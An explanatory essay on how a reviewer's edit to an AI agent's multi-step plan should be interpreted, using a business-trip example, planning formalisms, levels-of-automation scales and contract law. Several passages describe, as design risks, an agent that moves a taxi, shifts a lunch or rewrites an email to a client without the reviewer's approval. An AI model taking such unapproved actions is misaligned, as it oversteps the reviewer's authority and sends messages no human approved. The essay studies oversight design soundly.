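# What a Human Edit to an AI Agent's Plan Should Formally Mean

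## What a reviewer changes when editing an agent's plan

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. For example, an agent arranging a user's business trip buys a flight instead of just listing options as a chatbot would. The definition in the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds that an agent perceives its environment, works with a degree of autonomy and uses tools as needed.

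Most such agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text. To do something like book a flight, the model issues a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool, such as a flight-booking service, and its arguments, such as a flight number and a passenger's name. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, every tool has a unique name and a schema, which formally describes the parameters the tool accepts. AG-UI's *Tool calls*, a chapter of a draft protocol that links agents to the applications people use, defines a tool call as "the agent asking for something to be done". Other software has to carry out the request, so a person can step in before that happens.

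Before anything runs, the agent puts forward a proposal. A person, the reviewer, can let it run, stop it, or change it and let the changed version run. The last response is an edit. People often edit AI work. In *Kolab*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 professionals working with agents on problems from their own jobs, and labelled 692 of their responses to the AI's outputs. The professionals adopted 65.9% of these outputs as they were, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. One architect asked for a room layout, kept its zoning and rebuilt the walls in drawing software to fix the circulation around the lobby. The professionals were responding to finished outputs rather than actions awaiting permission, so these percentages may not apply to tool calls.

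### A trip in five steps

Suppose that an agent proposes this plan for a business trip, with a spending limit of $600:

| Step | Action | Cost | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flight arriving at 10:00 | $320 | – |
| B | Hotel | $180 | – |
| C | Taxi from the airport at 10:30 | $40 | A |
| D | Lunch with a client at 12:30 | – | C |
| E | Email sending the client the schedule | – | B and D |

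A plan is a set of actions, with an order and dependencies between them, for reaching a goal. Automated planning, the branch of computer science that studies plans, has precise terms for these parts. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of slides for a planning textbook, describes an action by its name and parameters, its preconditions, its effects and its cost. A precondition must be true before the action can run, and an effect is what the action makes true. For example, a taxi ride from the airport could have the precondition that the traveller is there at 10:30 and the effect that the traveller is in the city in time for lunch.

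Nau writes γ(s, a) for the state that results from performing action a in state s. It is defined only if the preconditions of a hold in s. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ can run from a starting state s₀ if each action is possible in the state produced by the earlier ones, with γ(s₀, a₁) = s₁, γ(s₁, a₂) = s₂, and so on up to sₙ. The plan is valid if the goal also holds in sₙ. Computing these states relies on the rule that an action changes only the facts named in its effects, so taking a taxi, for example, leaves a hotel booking in place.

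The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, here $320 + $180 + $40 = $540. The spending limit is a separate condition from the goal, since a plan can reach its goal and still exceed the limit.

For the dependencies, Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, use the causal link, a triple made up of a producer, a fact and a consumer. The producer is the action that makes the fact true, and the consumer is the action that needs it as a precondition. The trip has four such links:

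- ⟨A, traveller at the airport by 10:30, C⟩
- ⟨C, traveller in the city by 12:30, D⟩
- ⟨D, time and place of the lunch, E⟩
- ⟨B, address of the hotel, E⟩

Drawing each action as a point and each link as an arrow gives a dependency graph, here A → C → D → E and B → E. The agent can book the hotel at any time before it sends the email, so four orders of the five steps are consistent with the arrows.

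A link also has to hold until the action that depends on it runs. The textbook chapter *Partial-Order Planning* requires that each precondition is either true at the start or the result of an earlier action, and that nothing makes it false before it is needed. The lecture slides *Automated (AI) Planning* give the example of a traveller who buys plane tickets and then drops them to free both hands for the taxi door. The traveller won't have the tickets at the airport unless he or she picks them up again.

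### The reviewer changes the flight

The reviewer finds a $250 flight that arrives at 13:00 and replaces A with it. The total falls from $540 to $470, so the plan is better on cost alone.

The edited plan no longer works. The taxi comes two and a half hours before the traveller lands, the lunch begins half an hour before the landing, and the email promises the client a meeting that the traveller cannot attend. Only the hotel booking is unaffected. The footprint of an edit is the edited step and every later step that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Here, the footprint is steps A, C, D and E.

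A planner with a list of causal links would find the fault, because the taxi ride depends on a fact that the new flight does not produce. Ordinary booking tools have no such list. The agent makes its calls before the day of travel, and a taxi firm will accept a booking for 10:30 whether or not the passenger can be there. A tool definition under the Model Context Protocol covers the tool's name, its description and the form of its inputs and outputs, but has no dedicated field for what must be true of the world before the call. Since "10:30" is a well-formed time, all five calls could succeed, and nobody would notice the problem until the passenger missed lunch.

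### Approval, rejection and edit as functions

The difference between the three responses becomes clearer if each is treated as a function that takes a proposal and returns what will run. Let π stand for the proposed plan. Then

approve(π) = π

reject(π) = ∅

where ∅ means that nothing runs. Anyone who knows the proposal and the response knows what the agent may now execute. A rejection does leave open what the agent will try next, but the next attempt is a new proposal, which the reviewer can inspect in turn.

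An edit to a single tool call is just as definite when nothing depends on that call. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a widely used toolkit for building agents, defines an edit as modifying the call before it runs. If the reviewer changes call a to a′, then a′ runs.

A plan is different. The function now needs the reviewer's change as a second input, and even with that input its value is unsettled:

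edit(π, A → A′) = ?

The result should contain the new flight A′. The reviewer has given no instruction about the other four steps. The agent could run them as written, which books the useless taxi. It could keep the flight and the hotel and drop the rest. It could move the taxi, ask the client for a later meeting and rewrite the email. Or it could stop and ask the reviewer what to do. All of these options respect the reviewer's change. The right one depends on what the edit means. An edit may replace one action, constrain the whole plan, open a negotiation or reveal a preference.

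Under Nau's rule, whatever an action does not name stays as it was. The hotel room stays booked during the taxi ride because the ride does nothing to the booking. The rule describes how the world responds to actions, so it does not settle what a reviewer meant by leaving the taxi unchanged. The reviewer may have wanted it at 10:30, assumed that it would move with the flight, or never looked at that line.

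He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, built more than one treatment of the remaining steps into the same program. Their plans are graphs of subtasks, with arrows for the data that pass from one subtask to the next. A user can alter the graph directly, in which case the program applies exactly those operations to the old plan P₀ and leaves the rest alone:

P′ = apply_ops(P₀, Δ)

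Here Δ is the user's change and P′ is the new plan. A user can also comment on the whole plan. A language model then writes the new plan, P′ = planner(P₀, Δ), and may alter any part of the original. If the user instead comments on a selected part S₀, the model rewrites only that part, and the program joins it to the unchanged remainder: P′ = planner(S₀, Δ) ⊕ (P₀ \ S₀).

The researchers tested the model's revisions on 1,150 deliberately damaged plans. When the model rewrote only the selected part, 28 of the rewritten parts did not fit back into the plan because the inputs and outputs at the boundary did not match. The 10:30 taxi would pass a check for such mismatches, because its problem is in the real world, not in the format of its data. On the arithmetic problems, where He and colleagues also ran the revised plans, selective rewriting gave the correct final answer in 54.5% of cases on average,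 against 84.0% when the model could rewrite everything. Missing context explains some of the gap, since selective rewriting reached 65.7% when the model could see the full plan. Both selective versions left the steps outside the selection unchanged, but the whole plan still often failed.

Technical standards have been slower to address edits than refusals. The Model Context Protocol recommends confirmation prompts and that a person always be able to "deny tool invocations", but it has no rule for a call that the person has changed. Developers of agent software do let people edit calls. Anthropic, for example, lists "approve with changes" among the possible responses to a tool request.

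### What a reviewer can edit

The change of flight altered one call, but reviewers can change other parts of a plan. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), participants received an AI agent's plan and were told to improve it, for example by correcting its reasoning, adding missing steps, removing irrelevant content or reordering sections. Users of He and colleagues' program could also merge two subtasks, split one in two, or redraw the arrows between them. For an agent that acts through tools, it is useful to distinguish changes to a call's argument, a whole step, the order of steps, a constraint and the goal.

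An argument is the smallest thing a reviewer can change. Moving the taxi from 10:30 to 13:30 changes one value in one call. Switching flights is the same kind of edit if the booking tool stays the same and only the flight number changes, but it affects four of the five steps. Switching hotels affects only the hotel and email steps. The size of an edit on the screen is therefore a poor guide to how much of the plan needs rechecking.

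Reviewers can also add, remove or replace a whole step, for example by replacing a flight with a train journey. The line between a new argument and a new step depends partly on how the software is designed. In LangChain's default mode, a reviewer can change which tool a call uses, while a newer mode lets the reviewer change only the tool's arguments.

Removing a step can affect earlier steps as well as later ones. Borrajo and Veloso show this with a robot that has to pick up two objects in two different rooms. Its plan has six actions: move, prepare the object, grasp it, then the same three actions for the other object. After the first move, another agent hands the robot the second object. The goal no longer needs the second grasp, so the program deletes the link between them. It then removes that grasp, the preparation that served only the grasp, and the move to the second room. Two actions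 remain. Similarly, when a reviewer cancels the lunch in the trip, the taxi can still run, but no step left in the dependency graph needs it. The taxi comes before the lunch, so it is outside the edit's footprint, and a check of later steps alone would miss it.

Changing the order of steps can be harmless. The agent can book the hotel before the flight because the hotel booking doesn't depend on the flight. But the email depends on the hotel booking, so if the agent sends it first, the client receives a schedule without an address.

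A constraint limits the plan without naming any step. If the reviewer lowers the spending limit from $600 to $500, the original $540 plan is too expensive, and the agent has to choose how to save $40. It could book the $250 flight or a $140 hotel. If the reviewer swaps the flight instead, the agent knows what to change but has to guess whether the reviewer cared about the price, the later arrival or something else.

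A change to the goal affects more of the plan than any other edit. If the reviewer decides that a video call will do instead of a lunch, there is no reason to fly, stay overnight or take a taxi. The goal and constraints define the problem that the plan has to solve, while arguments, steps and their order are parts of the plan itself. When the reviewer changes the problem, the agent may need to reconsider even steps that were compatible with one another.

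### Two open questions

An edited plan combines choices by the agent and the reviewer, whereas classical planning, as Nau notes, assumes a world with only one actor. The agent chose the hotel, taxi, lunch and email, and the reviewer chose the flight. If the software changes only the flight, the plan that runs will combine a 13:00 arrival with a 10:30 taxi, which neither of them chose.

The AG-UI draft forbids an application from representing a call as user-approved when it was not. How that rule applies to the taxi is unclear, because the reviewer saw the taxi in the proposal and let the plan go ahead, but it was booked there to meet a different flight. Before the changed plan runs, someone has to decide whether having the new flight in place is enough, or whether the taxi, the lunch and the email must fit it too. If the client waits alone at 12:30, responsibility could fall on the reviewer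 who changed the flight, the developer who built the agent, or the operator, the organisation that put it to use.

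## Where editing falls on scales of automation

Long before language models existed, engineers developed scales to describe how work is divided between people and machines. A level of automation is a position on such a scale, which usually runs from a person doing the whole task to a machine doing it alone. If editing had a clear place on one of these scales, that place might help settle what happens to the taxi, the lunch and the email when the reviewer changes the flight.

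### Approving, vetoing and changing

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out the best-known scale. They were studying how people control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, and they distinguished ten levels:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out |
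| 2 | The computer works out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the human can ignore |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the human in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did |
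| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all |

The trip agent starts at level 5, because it has chosen the bookings and will make them if the reviewer approves. Level 5 no longer fits once the reviewer swaps the flight, because the reviewer has not approved what the agent chose. Level 3, where the human can ignore the computer's suggestion, is closer. But the reviewer has ignored only one of five steps and still expects the agent to carry out some version of the rest.

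The gap comes from how Sheridan and Verplank defined their levels. As Kaber and Endsley (1997) explain in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, each level divides the functions "gets", "selects", "approves", "starts" and "tells" between the human and the computer. None of these functions covers changing an option. This hardly matters for a single tool call, because the reviewer can turn down the agent's option, get another, select it and let the agent start it. But a reviewer can edit a plan without either selecting or turning down one of its steps, such as a 10:30 taxi to meet a 13:00 flight.

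Engineers at the time were already familiar with editing. The MIT laboratory where Sheridan worked was developing SUPERMAN, a computer-controlled mechanical arm. Its operator entered a string of commands and could then change, insert, duplicate or delete a line. The operator could also mark a series of positions as relative or absolute. Relative positions shifted with the first one, so a program for unscrewing a nut worked wherever the nut was. Absolute positions stayed as recorded, which suited a box that always stood in the same place. SUPERMAN's operators were editing their own programs, whereas the reviewer of the trip is editing a machine's proposal. Still, the operators had to specify in advance whether later movements would follow a change to an earlier one, and the trip plan does not specify this for the taxi.

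### One plan at several levels

A ten-step ladder treats a job as a single decision. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead assign separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. The trip agent, for instance, could search for flights and compare their prices by itself, ask the reviewer before choosing one, and then book it by itself. On this model, a reviewer who changes the flight lowers the automation of the decision but not of the searching, comparing or booking.

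*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) also divides the task into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Two of its ten levels sound like editing. At level 4, shared control, the human and the computer both generate and implement options, but only the human selects. At level 6, blended decision making, they generate and select options together, and the computer implements the result.

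Neither level fits the whole edited trip. Suppose that the agent responds to the new flight by moving the taxi to 13:30 without asking. The steps then end up at different levels:

| Step | Who generated the option | Who selected it | Who implements it | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flight | Agent and reviewer | Reviewer | Agent | 5, decision support |
| Hotel, left as proposed | Agent | Reviewer | Agent | 7, rigid system |
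| Taxi, moved by the agent | Agent | Agent | Agent | 9, supervisory control |

Before the edit, all of these steps were at level 7, since the agent generated a single option for each and the reviewer had the final say. The edit gave the reviewer more control over the flight and less over the taxi. If the reviewer's choice of a cheaper flight also led the agent to rewrite the email without asking, the agent would send a client a message that no human had approved.

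Kaber and Endsley tested their levels on 30 university students, who had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. The students cleared fewer boxes when they and the computer both generated strategies than when the students did so alone and the computer only helped to carry them out. In a 1999 paper, Endsley and Kaber likewise found that performance was worse when the human and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. An edit is a form of joint generation, so these results count somewhat against editing. However, the students were working against moving targets, and Kaber and Endsley thought that the extra strategizing might have overloaded them. A reviewer with ten minutes to look at a travel plan is under much less pressure.

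### Drivers, collaborators and approvers

SAE J3016 defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. Up to level 2, the driver has to watch the road even if the car steers and controls its own speed. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the person must take over when prompted. At levels 4 and 5, nobody needs to be ready to take over.

These levels have no place for an edit either. A driver who grabs the wheel is taking over the driving. The closest thing to changing a plan would be a passenger adding a stop on the way home, but the standard excludes the choice of destinations and stops from the driving task, so a level 4 car stays at level 4 even if the passenger changes the whole journey.

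*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user, and one of these roles includes editing. It illustrates them with one agent, which is asked at each level to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The paper uses "operator" to mean the person using the agent, not the organisation that deploys it.

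| Role of the user | What the user can do to the plan |
|---|---|
| Operator | Makes the plan, with help from the agent on request |
| Collaborator | Changes, deletes or adds steps directly, and can take over the work |
| Consultant | Asks for changes, after which the agent regenerates the plan |
| Approver | Sees the plan, but only confirms or rejects particular actions |
| Observer | Can watch the agent or switch it off |

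A reviewer who types in a new flight number is acting as a collaborator, while one who writes "find something cheaper" is acting as a consultant. Many tools mix these roles. LangChain's toolkit can let a user approve, edit or reject the same tool call, so a user might act as an approver by accepting a hotel booking and, seconds later, as a collaborator by editing a flight booking.

Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should handle a consultant's requested change when it "triggers a cascade of other changes". Collaborators face the same problem in the taxi example.

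The names of the levels can also mislead. The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is the consultant and the human asks it for help. Morris and colleagues also expect autonomy to rise as AI becomes more capable. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as the developer's choice, since a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. On their view, editing does not become obsolete as agents improve, because the developer can still offer it.

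*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) ranks human interventions by the mental effort they require. For decisions about individual cases, the lowest level is to reject the AI's decision and let the AI resume later. At level 2, the user can modify the decision, for example by changing the quantity in a warehouse order. Level 3 covers changes to the data or rules behind the decision, level 4 covers experiments with such changes, and level 5 covers changes for future cases. At level 6, the user intervenes in several cases that depend on one another and has to be aware of the side effects.

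Swapping the flight is closer to level 6 because of its footprint, though it resembles level 2. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them in an experiment.

### Descriptions and duties

Sheridan and Verplank's levels, like Endsley and Kaber's, describe who does what without prescribing who should do it. The 2000 model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens is meant to help designers decide what to automate. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo used it this way for soldiers who supervise several robotic vehicles. They recommended a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, and treated decisions separately.

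SAE J3016 goes further, because its levels specify whether the driver or the car has to watch the road and who has to respond when something goes wrong. It sets no performance requirements, but regulators can attach requirements to its levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) similarly ties controls to Feng and colleagues' roles, and calls for stricter controls on agents with more autonomy.

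Feng and colleagues offer their examples as descriptions, not recommendations. They also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. The edited trip would be a useful test case because an agent certified for collaboration might accept the reviewer's change to the flight and then rebook the taxi on its own, which is more autonomy than the reviewer had seen in the original proposal. A certificate would need to cover what the agent does after an edit as well as how it asks for one. Legal responsibility for the result depends on the law, not on the agent's level.

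### Does more automation make people worse at stepping in?

The level of automation also affects how well people perform when they have to intervene. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues meta-analysed 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if the machine did more of a function, such as analysing information, or if it took on a later function as well, such as choosing an action.

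Few of the original papers reported effect sizes. Onnasch and colleagues therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people did, and measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 means that it always went with worse ones. They then averaged τ across the experiments:

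| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. All three averages were statistically significant, though the last only barely. More automation therefore tended to help people while it worked but leave them less prepared for when it failed.

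The trade-off was sharper in six experiments that compared automation of information analysis with automation that also helped to choose or carry out actions. The average τ in these experiments was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure must come from very few experiments, since only nine of the 18 measured performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that people stay more aware of the situation when they choose actions themselves, and advised keeping people involved in those choices when they might have to take over.

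This is a reason to let reviewers edit. Someone who has compared flights and picked one will probably know more about the flight than someone who clicked "approve". But the meta-analysis compared degrees of automation and did not compare editing with approval. Knowing more about the flight also may not help the reviewer notice the taxi.

The results may also not carry over to real workplaces. All but four of the experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning report that, in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex industrial processes, models from human-factors research were of little use in predicting how people performed.

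### Do levels hide how people and machines depend on each other?

Some critics object to the very idea of levels. On a single scale, more automation means less human control, as if the two were dividing a fixed amount of work. In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues called the usefulness of such levels one of the myths of autonomous systems. They argued that levels obscure interdependence, or how people and machines rely on each other in a shared task. Sheridan, too, later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

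Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots, begins with this interdependence. For each part of a task, the designer asks who can do it and who could help. The answers determine what each party must be able to observe and predict about the other, and what it must be able to direct the other to do. In the trip, the reviewer would need to see that the taxi depends on the flight, know whether the agent will move the taxi, and be able to tell the agent not to move it. The agent would need to know whether the reviewer chose the 13:00 arrival for its price or for its time. A good edit depends on this information, and a level of automation contains none of it.

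*Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design* (Endsley, 2018) defends the use of levels. Levels make it possible to compare designs. Onnasch and colleagues could combine 18 experiments with different tasks and machines only because they could rank the designs in each experiment by degree of automation. They acknowledged that they could not have ranked two systems if one had automated an earlier function more fully and the other a later one, but none of the 18 experiments involved such a comparison. The edited trip is similarly hard to rank. The reviewer took over the choice of flight while the agent took over the choice of taxi time, so it is unclear whether the plan as a whole became more or less automated.

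Levels of automation can help a developer decide whether reviewers may edit, which steps they may edit, and whether the agent has to ask before changing anything else, but they don't determine which plan should run after an edit. Two travel agents could both treat the reviewer as a collaborator, and one might still book the taxi as proposed while the other moved it. Designers of mixed-initiative planning systems, in which a person and a program both change parts of one plan, have had to write rules for such cases.

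## Five meanings an edit can have

To write a rule for the taxi, a designer first has to decide what an edit means. Suppose that a reviewer replaces action a in plan π with action a′. At least five readings are possible, and they lead to different trips:

| Reading | What the edit tells the agent | What runs after the change of flight |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Run a′ in place of a and leave the rest alone | 13:00 flight, hotel, 10:30 taxi, 12:30 lunch, email with the old schedule ($470) |
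| Constraint | Find a plan that contains a′ | 13:00 flight, hotel, 13:30 taxi, 14:30 lunch, email with the new schedule ($470) |
| Counter-proposal | Consider a′ and reply | Nothing until the agent and the reviewer accept the same plan |
| Evidence of preference | Work out what the reviewer wants from the choice of a′ | Possibly a third flight that the reviewer never mentioned |
| Standing rule | Make the same change in similar cases | One of the plans above, plus a similar change to later trips |

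The constraint row assumes that the goal is to have lunch with the client that day, and that the client is free at 14:30.

### Substitution

If the reviewer replaces the i-th step of π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, substitution gives

sub(π, aᵢ → a′) = ⟨a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, a′, aᵢ₊₁, …, aₙ⟩

Substitution makes the outcome of an edit easy to predict, because every step that will run is one that the agent proposed or the reviewer typed. It also preserves the reviewer's authority, since the agent can't treat a change of flight as permission to change the hotel. The 13 participants in a user study by He and colleagues felt that direct changes to a plan matched their intentions more closely than written feedback did, although written feedback took less mental effort. Even in writing, they usually specified what to change (169 of 178 messages), and only the remaining messages described a problem for the program to fix.

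Sometimes the reviewer wants a plan that looks broken. Suppose a colleague who is already at the airport will take the 10:30 taxi and start the lunch alone. The reviewer then needs the agent to leave those steps as they are, because rescheduling the taxi would strand the colleague.

Most people who pick a later flight have made no such arrangement, and for them substitution produces a useless taxi booking. Automated policy checks might not catch it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that existing policy engines judge one request at a time, while the risk with agents often lies in a sequence of requests. For example, a company's travel policy could allow both a 13:00 flight and a 10:30 taxi when each is checked separately.

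Substitution is therefore safest when no other step depends on the one the reviewer changed. Otherwise, the reviewer has to find and fix the dependent steps by hand, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

### Constraint

A reviewer who changes the flight may instead mean "give me a plan with this flight in it". The agent then adds the flight to the planning problem as a requirement and solves the problem again.

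*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic et al., 2021) shows how to add a constraint to a planning problem when a person questions a plan. In its notation, Π is a planning problem and φ is a property that a plan either has or lacks, such as containing a certain action. Π × φ is a restricted problem whose solutions all solve Π and have the property φ. If an edit is read as a constraint, the agent runs a solution of Π × φ, where φ is "contains a′ and does not contain a".

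Krarup and colleagues first showed plans to 15 people, who asked 168 questions about them. About 90% of the questions had the form "why A rather than B?" The most common question, asked 75 times, was why an action was in the plan. Another 35 questions were about why the plan used one action instead of another, which corresponds to a substitution edit. To answer "why not B?", the researchers build a plan that includes B and let the person compare it with the original.

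Planners usually accept a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal. They have no separate place for the demand that a plan contain a particular action, so Krarup and colleagues compile the demand into the problem, which means rewriting it in terms that the planner already understands. For the 13:00 flight, A′, the procedure would be:

1. Put the question in a standard form: "Why is booking flight A′ not used, rather than being used?"
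2. Create a new fact, has_done_A′, which is false at the start.
3. Give the action of booking A′ an extra effect that makes this fact true.
4. Add the fact to the goal G, so that the new goal is G′ = G ∪ {has_done_A′}. No plan can now reach the goal without booking A′.
5. Give the rewritten problem to the same planner as before.
6. Check the new plan against the original problem and show it next to the old plan.

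In the last step, the program colours the actions to show which ones are new, unchanged, rescheduled or gone.

To forbid the original flight, A, the program creates a fact, not_done_A, that is true at the start and must be true at the end. Booking A makes it false, and no action can make it true again, so any plan that books A fails.

Replacing the flight requires both changes. If the agent only had to include A′, it could book both flights, put the traveller on the 10:00 one and leave the other ticket unused. That plan would cost $790, so the $600 limit rules it out, but an $800 limit would allow it.

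Something similar happened in Krarup and colleagues' own example, a warehouse where two robots named Tom and Jerry carry pallets to shelves. When a user asked why Tom had not set up a certain shelf, the planner sent Tom to set it up and then resumed the old plan. The new plan took 23.004 units of time instead of 20.003, and neither robot used the shelf. The researchers then required that a chain of effects link the new action to a goal. The planner met this requirement by having Tom put a pallet down on the shelf and pick it up again, which lengthened the plan to 29.003.

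Krarup and colleagues also describe a way to replace an action without moving it. The program keeps all the steps before the replaced action, adds the new one, and plans afresh from the state that results:

⟨a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, b, a′₁, …, a′ₘ⟩

Here b is the user's action and a′₁ to a′ₘ are the newly planned steps. In the warehouse, a user asked why Tom set up a shelf instead of loading a pallet. Having Tom load a pallet left both robots holding pallets with no shelf ready. A robot can't set up a shelf while carrying something, so the answer was that no plan could reach the goal from there.

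This method gives odd results when the order of steps is arbitrary, as it is for the hotel and the flight. The hotel stays as proposed if it comes before the flight, but the planner may choose a different hotel if it comes after.

The main advantage of the constraint reading is coherence. Every solution of Π × φ reaches the goal, so the taxi will meet the plane if the planning problem describes the world correctly. A constraint can also improve a plan. When Krarup and colleagues added random constraints to difficult problems, many of the new plans were better than the originals, because the planner had not found the best plan the first time.

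The drawback is that the agent may change steps that the reviewer didn't want to change. The constraint mentions only flights, so a planner that minimises cost could also switch to the $140 hotel. Such side effects were rare in He and colleagues' benchmark. When a language model rewrote a whole plan in response to feedback, an average of 97% to 100% of the steps outside the intended change stayed the same, depending on the type of change. But even one unexpected change can matter if the step sends an email or spends money.

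The result also depends on how the original problem was written. If the goal includes lunch at 12:30, the 13:00 flight makes the problem unsolvable. If the goal is only to have lunch with the client, the planner can move the lunch to 14:30, and it will do so without asking unless the problem also includes the client's calendar. The reviewer may never have seen the goal.

Solving the problem again can also fail for lack of time. The planner that Krarup and colleagues tested found no solution to 86 of 840 constrained problems within its limit of three or six minutes. It failed on 30 of the 120 problems that forbade an action.

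### Counter-proposal

The reviewer may instead be making an offer in return. The agent then runs a plan π′ only when both sides have accepted it:

run(π′) only if accepted(agent, π′) and accepted(reviewer, π′)

Sidner observed in *On Discourse relations, rhetorical relations and rhetoric* that collaborators cycle through proposals, rejections, counter-proposals, modifications and retractions. *An Artificial Discourse Language for Collaborative Negotiation* (Sidner, 1994) represents such exchanges in a formal language. Each message shows what its sender believes, and the two parties negotiate until they hold the same belief or fail to agree.

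Rich and Sidner (1998), in *COLLAGEN*, used two of the language's message types in a program that helps people plan air travel. One is PFA, for "propose for accept". If the reviewer proposes the new flight at time 2, the message is

PFA(2, reviewer, SHOULD(book A′), agent)

The reviewer's PFA means that the reviewer believes the agent should book A′, says so, and intends the agent to believe it too. The other type is AP, for "accept proposal". If the agent replies with AP, both hold the belief. If the agent has found the problem with the taxi, it can reply with its own PFA, proposing to move the taxi and the lunch as well.

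Rich and Sidner's sample session includes a similar conflict. A user planning a trip from Boston to three other cities and back restricts the search to American Airlines, and no itineraries remain. The agent searches the flight database for an airline that would help, then proposes adding United. It waits for one extra click, the user's "Ok", before changing anything. The search then finds four itineraries. The session was a demonstration rather than an experiment, and Rich and Sidner left a general facility for negotiation to future work.

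*A Plan-Based Model for Response Generation in Collaborative Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Chu-Carroll and Carberry, 1994) describes what an agent should check before it replies, as part of a cycle of proposing, evaluating and modifying. Its program advises university students. When a student proposes an action, the program checks whether the action serves its intended purpose, whether the student can carry it out, and whether the program has a much better alternative to suggest. It starts with the most general action in the proposal, since there is no point in improving a detail of something that can't work.

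For example, a student wants to meet a seminar requirement and asks who is teaching AI. The program infers that the student is proposing to take AI for this purpose. It points out that AI is not a seminar course, and removes AI from the proposal only if the student agrees. It keeps the step of taking a course and leaves the choice of course blank, to preserve as much of the student's proposal as possible.

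Chu-Carroll and Carberry require agreement because they consider it uncooperative to change a shared plan without the other party's consent. The student can also dispute the program's correction, which starts the cycle again.

In the trip example, the cycle would catch the conflict before anyone spent money. It would also combine the agent's knowledge of the taxi and lunch times with the reviewer's knowledge of why the later flight is attractive. If the reviewer answers that the client has already cancelled the lunch, the agent can drop it instead of moving it.

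This reading's weakness is that it gives the agent a veto. A student and an adviser can reasonably need each other's agreement, but a reviewer with authority over the trip shouldn't need to persuade the software. The cycle of proposals also has no fixed end, and the $250 fare may sell out before the two sides agree. One remedy is for the agent to object at most once and then follow the reviewer's decision, if the reviewer is allowed to authorise the action.

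### When a changed acceptance becomes a new offer

Contract law has dealt with the same ambiguity. A buyer who replies "yes, but deliver on Friday" has partly accepted an offer and partly changed it. Article 19 of the UN convention on the international sale of goods, known as the CISG, sets out what happens next:

- A reply that looks like an acceptance but changes the offer is a rejection and a counter-offer.
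- If the changes are not material, however, the reply is an acceptance, and the changes become part of the contract unless the person who made the offer objects without undue delay.
- Changes to the price, payment, quality or quantity of the goods, place or time of delivery, liability or the settlement of disputes count as material.

UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's commission on international trade law, collected decisions on the article. A German court found that a seller made a material change to an order for bacon by replying with an offer of "unwrapped" bacon. A Hungarian court found that a party's request to keep the contract confidential until a joint announcement was immaterial. Courts have not always followed the list literally. A French court treated a reply as an acceptance even though it adjusted the pricing terms and deferred the delivery of one item.

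If the agent's proposal is the offer, the reviewer's new flight would be a counter-offer because it changes a price and a time. A new greeting in the email to the client would be immaterial, and the agent could send the email at once. The rule also applies to the agent's changes. If the agent responds to the new flight by moving the lunch to 14:30, it has changed a time that the reviewer did not mention, and should wait for the reviewer's acceptance. According to UNCITRAL, one Austrian court held that changes in the other party's favour need no express acceptance. By analogy, an agent that finds the same taxi for $5 less could book it without asking.

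The comparison has limits. A buyer and a seller each have their own interests and can walk away, whereas the agent works for the reviewer. Article 19 also sorts changes by subject, not by how they affect other steps. Renaming a file would be a trivial change to most contracts, but in an agent's plan it could break every later step that uses the old name.

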